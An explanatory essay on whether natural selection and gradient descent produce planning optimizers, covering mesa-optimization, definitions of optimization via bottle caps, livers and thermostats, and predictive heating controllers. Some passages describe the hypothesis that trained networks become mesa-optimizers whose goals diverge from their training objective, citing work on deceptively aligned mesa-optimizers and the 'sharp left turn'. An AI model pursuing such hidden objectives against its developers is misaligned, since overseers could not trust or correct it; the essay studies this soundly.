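# Why natural selection produced both reflexive and planning organisms, and what that suggests about gradient descent

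## The question: when does a selection process produce an optimizer?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce spread through a population. It has produced both organisms that plan and organisms that don't. A bacterium swims by a simple chemical rule. A digger wasp digs a burrow, stocks it with prey and lays an egg, in much the same order each time. A person can imagine two ways of getting to the airport and take the one more likely to work.

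The philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted organisms by where their trial and error takes place. In "Darwinian" creatures it happens only across generations, as selection removes the badly built. "Skinnerian" creatures also learn during their lives, repeating actions that brought rewards. "Popperian" creatures can try an action out internally and drop it before it does them any harm. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, argues for a demanding standard for Popperian creatures, which must have something inside them that assesses the consequences of an action they have not performed. Sensing the world is not enough, since even the simplest known bacteria do that. He thinks people meet the standard and some mammals and birds may.

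AI safety researchers took up this question because engineers make neural networks by a process that looks somewhat like natural selection. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers don't write the weights by hand, but use a training method that scores the network's performance and adjusts them. Since natural selection sometimes produces organisms that plan, even though it has no foresight, training might produce networks that plan, even if nobody intended it.

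### Two selection processes

A selection process generates variants, scores them, and keeps or adjusts towards the better ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection in 1970: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass the advantage on. Philosophers have found populations that meet these conditions and do not evolve, but the conditions cover the ordinary case. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs, which inherit the long legs. Enough rounds of selection can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye without any planning towards an eye.

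Gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of sifting a population. It needs an objective function, which is a rule that gives each candidate a score; here the score is usually an error, so lower is better. For each weight, calculus supplies a gradient, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. The method then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

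new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

Suppose a toy network has one weight, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)². If *w* starts at 1, the error is 4 and the gradient, 2(*w* − 3), is −4. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the error drops to 2.56. The next step takes *w* to 1.72 and the error to about 1.64. A step size of 1.1 would have moved the weight from 1 to 5.4, past the target of 3, and raised the error to 5.76.

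Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares gradient descent to finding low ground in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and then stopping it. For a small enough step, the error falls by roughly the step size times the square of the gradient, so it decreases wherever the ground slopes. The ball may still come to rest in a dip that is not the lowest point. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation and also shakes the ball out of some dips. In Hanada's example of a bad dip, several huskies in a set of photographs happen to stand in snow, and a network can lower its error on those pictures by treating snow as a sign of a dog.

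The snow rule scores as well as real dog recognition as long as snow in the pictures keeps predicting the right answer. Training scores a network's outputs and takes only coarse account of how the network produces them, for instance through a penalty on large weights. Natural selection likewise acts on what an organism does and the resources its body needs. So a routine and a planner do equally well if they behave the same way and neither incurs a larger penalty or needs more resources. These facts alone don't tell us which of the two either process will produce.

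### What counts as an optimizer

Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer strictly, as a system that internally searches through candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights to lower an error that the training program computes. So does a planning program that works through possible plans and picks the best.

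Whether a system meets the definition of an optimizer depends on what happens inside it, so its behaviour alone cannot settle the question. For example, fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One program could use such rules to look up its reply to each position, while another works out where every available move leads and chooses one that cannot lose. Only the second is an optimizer, even if both always play the same moves.

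Natural selection fits the definition less well than gradient descent does, because no part of it represents fitness. Some organisms just leave more descendants than others. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, though it grants that an argument can still treat evolution as analogous to the error function in training. This literature calls natural selection an optimizer by the same kind of analogy. Hubinger and colleagues use *base optimizer* for the outer process that does the shaping, and apply the term to natural selection "to a first approximation".

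A *mesa-optimizer* is an optimizer produced by another optimizer, called the base optimizer. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level down instead of up.) The term refers to the whole network, when the algorithm it runs is a search, and not to a smaller agent inside it. A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, the mesa-objective, which the programmers did not write. It is whatever objective the base optimizer happened to find that produced good scores in training.

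People can mean two things when they say what a system is "for". They can mean its purpose, which is the result that some optimizer shaped it to bring about, or its goal, which is the result that the system itself searches for ways to achieve. All optimized systems have a purpose, including bottle caps, but only those that search also have a goal.

A system's *policy* is the rule that maps what it senses to what it does. Everything that acts has a policy, including planners.

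- If the policy is "when thirsty, walk downhill", the animal follows a *fixed routine*: it never compares the predicted results of alternative actions. "Reflexive" describes a system that works this way.
- If the animal keeps turning towards damper air until the dampness reaches a set level, it uses *feedback control*. It acts to close the gap between a measured quantity and a set level, and predicts nothing.
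- If it turns left at a certain rock because turning left led to water before, it has a *habit*, and it may go on turning left after it has seen the pool dry up.
- If it has a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts what follows from an action, and uses it to compare left with right before moving, it is *planning*. Having seen the dry pool, it can go right without first making a wasted trip.

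Feedback control and habit are fixed routines in the broad sense, since neither compares predictions. A planner is an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions.

### The analogy and its caveat

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate the two levels. Natural selection favours organisms by their inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes reach later generations through their own offspring and those of their relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out heuristics that selection fixed in advance, without trying to achieve anything. Human behaviour draws on such heuristics too, but it also comes from goal-directed search in the brain, which lets people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. In this analogy, natural selection is the base optimizer and brains are mesa-optimizers.

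Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a blog post by Scott Alexander, gives an everyday example. Alexander evolved to feel hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening the refrigerator and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. An insect that mates with anything bearing a red dot doesn't have to work out what to do, because that specific behaviour evolved.

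Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and leave the careful arguments for later in the paper.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls humans "to some extent" an "existence proof" that selection can produce an optimizer. The argument has some force. People plan, and a process without foresight made them, so no general principle prevents such a process from making a planner. The hedge is still warranted, because one success doesn't show how often selection produces planners, and it carries over to gradient descent only if the differences between the two processes don't matter here. People plainly compare options, but the paper asserts without demonstrating that they compare them against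 one explicitly represented objective, as its strict definition requires. It also concedes that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. The paper predicted that mesa-optimizers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so it argued from theory instead of examples.

### Three inferences from one analogy

People draw at least three conclusions from human evolution, often together. These need to be separated, because evidence for one may not support another.

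The most modest claim is that a selection process can produce a planner. Alexander argues that evolution eventually moved beyond mechanical insects to humans, so gradient descent could in theory move beyond programs that sort cats from dogs. He adds that no law makes optimizers work better than systems that execute instincts. Later in the same post he makes the much stronger claim that we should expect gradient descent to come across planning eventually, because planning helps in a broad class of situations. The existence of humans isn't enough to support this, because natural selection also produced grass, which doesn't plan. Supporting it would require an account of when planning helps and whether selection can reach it. The second question is about *reachability*, meaning whether small steps, each roughly an improvement, lead from the present design to a given one. It may also matter whether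 the process must specify its product through a narrow channel, or *information funnel*, as evolution must specify a brain through a genome.

Another conclusion is that whatever planner emerges will aim at something other than the criterion that selected it. Humans like sugar, sex and company, and few of them care about the frequency of their genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that ancestral animals had to eat long before they could understand nutrition, so selection tied reward to sweetness, which tracked nutrition well enough at the time. Critics reply that training gives engineers far more control. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes breeding as a closer model than natural selection. In *The Standard Analogy*,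 a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the optimist argues that trainers can supply as much supervision as they like, whereas natural selection favored only reproductive success.

Natural selection produced human planners, but it has also solved a problem about the future with a fixed routine. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts. A squirrel that understood winter could hoard as part of a plan, but selection produced an urge to hoard instead, because that was far easier to find. The urge doesn't work very well. The few studies they cite suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide, apparently mostly because they forget where they put them. But it was good enough to get squirrels through the winter.

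The boldest conclusion is that once a planner exists, its abilities will grow much faster than selection could have added them. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, calls this expected jump a "sharp left turn" and connects it to the claim about goals, arguing that good behaviour will not keep up with abilities. He observes that humans reached the moon without many generations of selection against bad rocket engineers. Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, replies that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, and in other animals nearly all that learning is lost when the animal dies. Culture let humans pass some of it on. Pope estimates that even if only one part in ten thousand survives, culture accumulates information about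 100,000 times faster than genes do. The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* finds this explanation incomplete, because progress also requires people who can tell good ideas from bad and build on the good ones, but it agrees that human evolution is a poor analogy for developing advanced AI.

This section is about whether, and when, selection produces an optimizer at all. The conclusions about goals and speed both depend on the more modest conclusion that it can, because a system that doesn't search has no goal that could diverge and no inner search that could race ahead. The modest conclusion doesn't depend on either of them, and a reader can accept it while agreeing with Pope about culture and with the breeders about control.

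*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that AI systems themselves now provide much more direct evidence. That is a good reason to look inside trained networks, but organisms are still worth studying because natural selection has produced both reflexive and planning ones many times. The cases to compare are a bottle cap, a thermostat, a bacterium, a digger wasp, the animals that plan, and trained neural networks.

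## The bottle cap: shaped by an optimizer, but not one itself

A bottle cap does its job well without working anything out, so it shouldn't count as an optimizer, but it does under one natural definition.

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan presented the example in a 2018 blog post, *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, and credited it to a conversation with Abram Demski, another researcher in the field. Filan worried that engineers might train a network to control something without knowing that it picks its actions by searching for those that score well on a measure of its own. Even if that measure had agreed with the engineers' measure so far, he would be wary of deploying the network, because it might bring about outcomes the engineers don't want when the two measures diverge. He wanted a definition of optimization that people could check against a program's source code before running it.

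### A test that the cap passes

Under one kind of definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. Filan attributes such definitions to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld.

Suppose the quantity is the amount of water in the bottle a month from now. With the cap on, nearly all the water will still be there, even if somebody knocks the bottle over. With no cap, or with a random variant that has a hole or fits loosely, water will evaporate or spill. The actual cap keeps much more water in the bottle than either alternative, so by this definition it is optimizing the amount of water in the bottle.

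Yudkowsky quantifies a similar idea in *Optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong that he revised in May 2026. A result reflects log₂(1/*p*) bits of optimization, where *p* is the chance of getting a result at least that good without optimization. If one in a million random lumps of plastic would seal a bottle, a working cap reflects about 19.9 bits.

We can't tell from that figure where the optimization took place. Hubinger and colleagues say the optimizer is the person who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in. They say image classifiers are similar, because training optimizes them for low error but they don't in general optimize anything themselves. So a product's success at what it was selected for is no evidence that it searches for anything. A snail's shell, for example, protects the snail very well but isn't an optimizer.

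Defenders of the definition can reply that the cap is more simply described as a rigid object of a certain shape than as something pursuing an outcome. Filan grants that this excludes the cap under Yudkowsky's fuller definition. *Optimization* explains the idea with chess. It is easier to predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a game than to predict his next move, so it helps to suppose that he wants to win. The same goes for the chess program Stockfish. It doesn't help to suppose that a ball rolling down a mountain wants to reach the bottom, because the ball follows the local slope and gets stuck in pits. Nor does it help to suppose that the cap wants to keep the water in, since someone who thought so might expect it to resist when a hand unscrews it.

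Filan was uncomfortable with this reply. He thinks systems that pursue an outcome badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from their source code, should still count as optimizers. He also objects that a definition based on the difficulty of mechanical prediction fails once somebody has the code and can compute what it will do. On his page, Yudkowsky maintains that Stockfish is more of an optimizer than the ball, even though people could in principle know Stockfish in more detail. This is useful for thinking about chess programs, but it makes the label depend on what is convenient for the person predicting, and Filan wanted it to depend on a fact about the program.

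### The liver and the bank balance

The appeal to simple descriptions works for the cap because a cap is simple. Filan's other example is his own liver. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. The liver therefore passes the counterfactual test. A preference for short descriptions may even favour the wrong answer, because "keeps the bank balance high" is much shorter than a full account of liver chemistry.

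Filan finds it more accurate to say that his liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion than to say that it optimizes his income, even if the more accurate description predicts its behaviour less precisely. The liver is linked to his income because natural selection favoured bodies that survive and reproduce, such bodies need working livers, and a person has to be alive to earn a salary. Filan later clarified that he denied only that the liver optimizes income. He does consider it an optimizer of something, since it reliably helps to keep conditions in the body steady.

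Readers of the post tried to repair the definition. One suggested describing the cap and the liver as "downstream" of an optimizer, meaning that some optimizer's objective does much better because they exist. Filan replied that this would make the earth's crust downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader proposed considering only a system's more direct effects. The liver affects wealth through its effect on health, so it would count as a health optimizer. But the same reasoning leads from health to blood chemistry to particular molecules, until the liver's objective is just a list of its exact physical effects. A penalty for complicated descriptions would prevent this, but the commenter suspected that a medical scientist and a layperson would stop at different points in the chain.

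Filan showed in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the counterfactual test also fails in the opposite direction. He borrowed the method from thought experiments about moral responsibility named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In one, Alice decides to shoot Bob, and does. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. The chip never activated, so Alice seems responsible even though she could not have done otherwise.

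In Filan's version, he plays Go and chooses moves by imagining where each would lead. The Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, unnoticed, and will take over if Filan starts playing very badly or dies. If we remove Filan or scramble his parts, his side becomes *more* likely to win. The test therefore implies that he isn't optimizing for a win, although he is searching for winning moves.

One reader was unsure that this succeeds. If Filan wanted his side to win above all else, then failing to hand the game to Shin is a flaw in his optimizing, and perhaps his real goal is to win by himself. This reply is weak when Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, and the reader conceded that mistaken agents are a problem. In the reader's example, a woman who likes paintings regularly presses a button because a lifetime of false evidence suggests that it creates them, when it actually destroys them.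 An observer who looked only at the results would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. To get this right, the observer needs to know something about her beliefs.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal a goal

Another approach is to infer which goal would explain a system's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that look for a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes or actions, that the behaviour would maximize. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover the *behavioural objective*. They distinguish it from the mesa-objective, which a mesa-optimizer actually uses in its search.

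The trouble is that arguably everything has a behavioural objective. For any system, we can define:

reward = 1 if the system takes the action that it in fact takes, and 0 otherwise

Every system perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving as it does, so saying that a bottle cap optimizes for behaving like a bottle cap tells us nothing new about caps. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a reward of zero for everything also fits all behaviour, because no alternative would have scored higher. They add that one could credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

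Researchers can rule out such goals by preferring simple reward functions or adding other assumptions, but the answer then depends partly on those assumptions. *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, doesn't treat trivial targets as a serious threat, though it suggests that a good definition would clarify what is wrong with them.

A more careful measure would test how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimizing something. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a measure of this kind by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a stone that craves cheese. It can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues may already exclude the stone, because on their measure a system can't be goal-directed towards something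 it can't affect. That would exclude the cap too, if we model it as having only one thing to do. Rajcic and Søgaard then imagine a mouse in a maze with a black hole that swallows it whichever way it turns. They think that whether the mouse has the goal of reaching the black hole depends on how the modeller formalizes its choices and what counts as affecting the outcome.

### Definitions that exclude the cap

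Hubinger and colleagues avoid these problems because their strict definition requires an internal search. A bottle cap has no objective and doesn't search through candidates. A liver doesn't compare possible chemical processes to find the most lucrative one. The Go player does compare moves, so he is an optimizer whoever is standing behind him. Hubinger told Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization was notoriously difficult to define and that the paper had defined it "in a very mechanistic way".

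This definition gives sensible answers in all three cases, but it excludes some powerful systems. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two things that people call optimization. In selection, a process tries many candidates and only the final choice matters, as when an algorithm searches for good network weights. In control, a system follows a single path through the world and every action counts. A heat-seeking missile could use a simple world model to track its target but steer by a formula, without comparing alternatives, so it would have no goal under the strict definition.

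Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before they start to search, though he doesn't call the strict definition wrong. Even by his standard, the cap is clearly not an agent, since it has no meaningful sensors or actuators. His distinction between search and control helps explain why the counterfactual test is so hard to apply. A search has an explicit set of candidates, so we can compare the winner with a random one, but a controller only ever does one thing, so the observer has to decide what it might have done instead.

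In his 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint proposed a broader definition that applies to whole physical systems. An *optimizing system* tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (*x*² − 2)². With a first guess of 1 and a step size of 0.05, its next estimates are 1.2, 1.33 and 1.39, and they approach 1.414. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 0.5 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 0.675, and the estimates again approach 1.414. A team of builders will likewise replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because if someone moves one, they come to rest in a different arrangement.

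The system is the bottle, the cap and the water, and the target states are those with the water inside. The only starting states that lead to a target state are the target states themselves, because nothing brings back a drop that is outside the bottle. The water stays where it is without converging on anything, so this is not an optimizing system.

Flint thinks the question about the liver rests on a mistake. A person working to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, because the person can overcome many obstacles to a higher bank balance. The liver is a necessary part of that system, but Flint thinks asking whether it is the part doing the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The Go game is less of a problem. Filan thinks Flint's definition implies that he is optimizing to win, though perhaps only against a weaker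 opponent.

The definition also includes some very simple systems. Flint accepts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak case, and a commenter added a metal bar whose temperature evens out. Another commenter noted that anyone can artificially enlarge the set of starting states by adding dummy variables that the system always resets to zero. The definition seems to exclude a program that finds a minimum by solving an equation in one step, since its estimates don't converge over time. *Defining optimization* accepts systems like the ball as optimizers but treats agents as the more interesting class.

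Flint's definition has a bigger drawback for the question of when selection produces planners. It distinguishes both trees and people from bottle caps, but not trees from people. A tree counts as a robust optimizing system because it can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down, yet Hubinger and colleagues use plants as their example of organisms that only carry out heuristics.

Locating the part of a system responsible for the optimization might help. *Optimizer*, another page on Dovetail's wiki, suggests comparing two states that differ only in one region. If one leads to optimization and the other doesn't, that is good evidence for attributing the optimization to that region. The liver is a problem for this rule too. If we swap a healthy liver for a failing one, the person stops earning, so we would attribute the rising bank balance to the liver. The page leaves open whether such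 a comparison is sufficient.

A commenter on Filan's post proposed a more modest definition, under which an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two actions that affect it, and connect the two so that its actions tend to increase some objective. The cap senses nothing and has only one option. The liver senses blood but not bank balances, so it could optimize something in the blood without optimizing wealth, which fits Filan's view of the liver. The definition's weak point is the word "option". The commenter would count bubbles in boiling water as optimizers for lower pressure if we say that they had the option of moving some other way. A thermostat also qualifies, so this definition is much easier to meet than one that requires internal search.

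*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy after learning that its actions had different effects. This separates the cap from its designer. If tight caps made bottles leak, a designer who found out would make looser ones, but a tight cap would stay tight. If Filan's income stopped depending on his health, his liver would work as before. One limitation, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge and Abel and colleagues also point out, is that whether a system counts as an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes.

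### Is there a fact about the mechanism?

When Filan later reviewed his own post, he still endorsed it and described agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. But as far as he knew, nobody had found a definition that would let people tell from a system's mechanism whether it was an optimizer. More recent sources suggest this is still true. *Defining optimization* reports that no formal definition is generally accepted, and warns that even a good one might not provide a practical test.

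In 2026 a LessWrong user asked *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* Someone replied that this is "kind of an open research question" but, much like Flint, considered a system more of an optimizer the more reliably it reaches the same target despite different starting conditions and obstacles. By that standard, the Go program AlphaGo, which always plays to win, is more of an optimizer than a raw language model, whose behavior changes radically with the prompt.

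Some researchers doubt that there is an observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent or what its goals are. Abel and colleagues argue that to call something an agent, people must choose where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) likewise treats a system's goals and beliefs as attributed by an observer, and another observer might attribute different ones. This is plausible for the cap, since keeping the water in matters to the designer and not to the cap. The choice of boundary matters too, because the cap alone contains no search, but a system that includes its designer does.

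Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective instead of the system. They also reject behaviour as a sufficient guide, and sort systems by how they process information:

- Class I systems react to inputs without memory.
- Class II systems have memory but process information by fixed rules.
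- Class III systems change those rules as a result of their own activity.

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. This criterion would exclude the cap because of its mechanism, as Filan wanted. But it can't be used to confirm that something is an optimizer, and it doesn't separate systems that search internally from those that don't. A chess program that searches the same way at every move and never learns is arguably in Class II, yet it is an optimizer in the strict sense.

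Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about looking inside a system, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and neither kind did better than chance. They acknowledge that the fault might still lie in the classifiers they used.

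The experiment is only weak evidence against the internal-search definition. It tested whether weights reveal which task a network has learned, and none of the networks had to plan. Asking whether a system generates and scores alternatives before it acts is narrower than asking what its goal is, and researchers may be able to answer the first question even when the goal remains open to interpretation.

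## The thermostat: feedback without foresight

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off accordingly, unlike a bottle cap, which behaves the same way whatever happens to the water. A traditional thermostat needs only a piece of metal that bends with the temperature.

The metal is a bimetallic strip, two different metals bonded face to face. According to UCSB Physics' *Bimetallic strip*, brass expands by 18 to 19 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, and steel by 10.8 to 12.5 millionths. If 10 cm of each warms by 10 °C, the brass grows by about 0.018 mm and the steel by about 0.012 mm. Because they are bonded, the strip bends, and its end moves much further than either metal stretches. In a thermostat the strip usually forms a coil. Its free end touches an electrical contact as the room cools, which starts the furnace, and pulls away as the room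 warms, which stops it. Turning the dial shifts the other end of the coil, which changes the temperature at which the furnace starts and stops.

### A house in a cold spell

A house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. Suppose one loses 0.25 kW for every degree of difference, needs 5 kWh to warm by one degree, and has a 10 kW heater. Then:

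change in temperature per hour = (heater power − 0.25 × (indoor − outdoor)) / 5

*Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (Schilt, Meister and Schuetz, 2026) simulates a house in Zurich using an equation of this form, with an extra term for sunlight and the same 10 kW limit.

The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. When it is 5 °C outside, the house loses about 3.75 kW. With the heater off, it cools by about 0.75 °C an hour and takes 2 hours 40 minutes to drop from 21 to 19. With the heater on, the house gains 6.25 kW more than it loses and gets back to 21 in a little over an hour and a half. The heater runs for about 37 percent of the time and uses 90 kWh a day.

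Then the outdoor temperature suddenly falls to −10 °C. The house now loses 7.5 kW, so it cools from 21 to 19 °C in 80 minutes and takes four hours to warm up again. The heater runs three quarters of the time and uses 180 kWh a day. The house still stays between 19 and 21 °C, although the thermostat has no outdoor sensor and nobody has touched the dial. If someone opens a window and later shuts it, the house returns to the same range, so the heated house, unlike the capped bottle, meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system.

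This kind of control can confuse an observer. In *The Road to Wanting*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scientist who studies houses without knowing about thermostats. The scientist would find that cold weather has no visible effect on indoor temperature and that houses burn more gas in winter without getting any warmer. Yudkowsky and Soares think similar feedback in the body is one reason medicine is so hard.

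### What the thermostat lacks

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a thermostat doesn't predict the results of its actions, search through possible actions, or learn from how things turn out. The engineer who designed it predicted that turning on the heater would warm the room, but the thermostat itself doesn't contain that prediction.

A house can go on warming after the furnace stops, so a thermostat that switched the furnace off only at the set temperature would overshoot. UCSB Physics describes the solution used in some thermostats, a small wire called an anticipator that gently heats the coil while the furnace is running, so the furnace switches off a little early. Here too, the engineer supplied the foresight, since the wire heats the coil in the same way whether or not the room is about to overshoot.

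Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the gap with a thermostat that turns on the heat below 70°F (about 21 °C) and whose thermometer gets stuck at 67°F (about 19 °C). The thermostat keeps running the heater even though the reading never rises. In the example house, on the day it is 5 °C outside, a sensor stuck just below 19 °C would leave the heater on until somebody intervened. The house would reach about 37 °C after a day and eventually level off near 45 °C.

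In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy described a similar problem in his own house. It was too hot upstairs because a valve had stuck open, so hot water kept flowing after the controls had signalled for it to stop. Switching everything off until the house cooled would have helped, and the system was physically able to do that, but nothing in it detected that the signal had failed. McCarthy and his household had to work that out themselves. He wanted a system that would know whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they hadn't.

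### A controller that looks ahead

Engineers can replace the thermostat with a *model predictive controller*, a program that uses a model of the house to predict the results of different heating schedules before choosing one. In steady weather it may behave much like a thermostat. If its objective is to keep the house near 20 °C without switching the heater too often, it will let the temperature drift down, heat the house for a while and stop. Someone who saw only the indoor temperature and the fuel bill might not be able to tell which device was controlling the heater.

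A thermostat and a controller that plans would respond differently to a forecast frost. Suppose it is −10 °C outside and the temperature is forecast to fall to −25 °C in eight hours and stay there for twelve. At −25 °C, a house at 20 °C loses 11.25 kW, which is more than the heater can supply. The thermostat does nothing to prepare. Once the frost arrives, it can only leave the heater on, and by the end the house is between 17.2 and 18.3 °C, depending on where the thermostat was in its cycle.

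The predictive controller has to keep the house at 19 °C or above. It simulates five schedules, each of which holds the house at 20 °C, then switches to full power at a different time and runs that way until the frost ends.

| Full power starts | Indoor temperature when the frost arrives | Lowest temperature during the frost | Energy over the 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the frost arrives | 20.0 °C | 17.7 °C | 180 kWh |
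| 2 hours before | 21.0 °C | 18.3 °C | 185 kWh |
| 4 hours before | 21.8 °C | 18.7 °C | 190 kWh |
| 6 hours before | 22.6 °C | 19.2 °C | 195 kWh |
| 8 hours before | 23.3 °C | 19.6 °C | 200 kWh |

It chooses to start six hours early because that is the cheapest schedule that keeps the house warm enough. It is an optimizer in the strict sense because it searches through candidate schedules and scores them against an objective in its own code. Someone who had heard the forecast could get a similar result from the thermostat by turning up the dial in time, but that person would be doing the planning.

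Real controllers usually calculate a plan instead of choosing one from a short list. Schilt and colleagues simulated controllers that calculate the best heating power for each interval over the next twelve hours, apply only the first step, then measure the room and recalculate ten minutes later. A controller that is trying to save energy could start heating too late if its forecast is too short. Six hours before the frost, for example, a twelve-hour forecast would cover only the first half of it, and the house could get through that half from a starting temperature of just 20.4 °C.

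A predictive controller's performance also depends on its objective. Schilt and colleagues ran two predictive controllers in the same simulated house for six days. One minimized the square of the heating power, and the other kept the room as close as possible to a set temperature. The first used 603 kWh and the second used 590, even though only the first was minimizing a measure of heating. The likely reason is that squaring penalizes short bursts of high power heavily, so the controller avoided them even when they would have saved energy overall. A thermostat can be badly set, but it can't fail by minimizing something slightly different from energy use.

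Looking ahead is also useful in real houses. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran a predictive controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. After adjusting for the weather, they estimated that it used 18.1 percent less heat-pump energy than a constant setting would have. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide (4.4 to 30.9 percent), and the estimate comes from only one house. They estimated that installing the system in another house would take about four days for instruments and commissioning and five more for the control software, so a simple metal-coil thermostat may be the better choice for many householders.

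Their controller kept the thermostat and adjusted its setting, much as the person who heard the forecast would. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in another occupied home. A computer at the Swiss university EPFL uses weather forecasts to choose a target heating power for each fifteen-minute period, and a simpler loop adjusts the temperature of the heating water every minute to meet that target. So a single system can plan at one level and use plain feedback at another.

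A stuck thermometer would defeat some predictive controllers too. A controller that has a fixed model and plans afresh from each reading will read 67°F, predict that heating will help, turn on the heat, and do the same ten minutes later. To detect a problem, it would have to compare its earlier predictions with what happened. The controller in the EPFL study does this, and sets its safety margins from the size of its past errors. But a plain thermostat could handle the fault without predicting anything if it had a timer that shut off the furnace after six hours without a rise in temperature. The test therefore shows whether a device responds to its own failures, which doesn't depend on whether it plans.

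### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes trying out many candidates from following a single path through the world, which helps to describe what the predictive controller adds. In selection, trying one candidate doesn't change how good the others are, whereas in control each action may change which options are available later. If the house gets too cold tonight, the controller can't go back and try different actions.

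The thermostat is purely a controller. The predictive controller is also a controller, because it gets only one real night, but it has a selection process inside it. It can simulate the night five times and discard four of the results, which takes very few resources. Demski says that putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to make a very powerful one. Chess programs do this. Every move in a game counts, but the program can consider many moves before making one.

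A plan that works in a system's model can fail in the real house if the model is wrong. Suppose the model assumes that the house loses 0.25 kW per degree, but it actually loses 0.3. The schedule that starts six hours early still does best in the simulation, with a predicted low of 19.2 °C, but the actual house falls to about 14.5 °C. The thermostat wouldn't prevent this either, because the heater is too weak. In milder weather, though, the same thermostat will keep the house in range at either rate of heat loss, and nobody has to measure that rate.

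Demski isn't sure where the line between selection and control falls. One of his hard cases is a gambler facing several slot machines with different unknown payouts. Playing one machine doesn't affect the others, which sounds like selection, but the gambler wins or loses real money on every play, so Demski calls it control. He also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, from outside and from inside, and that some systems need both.

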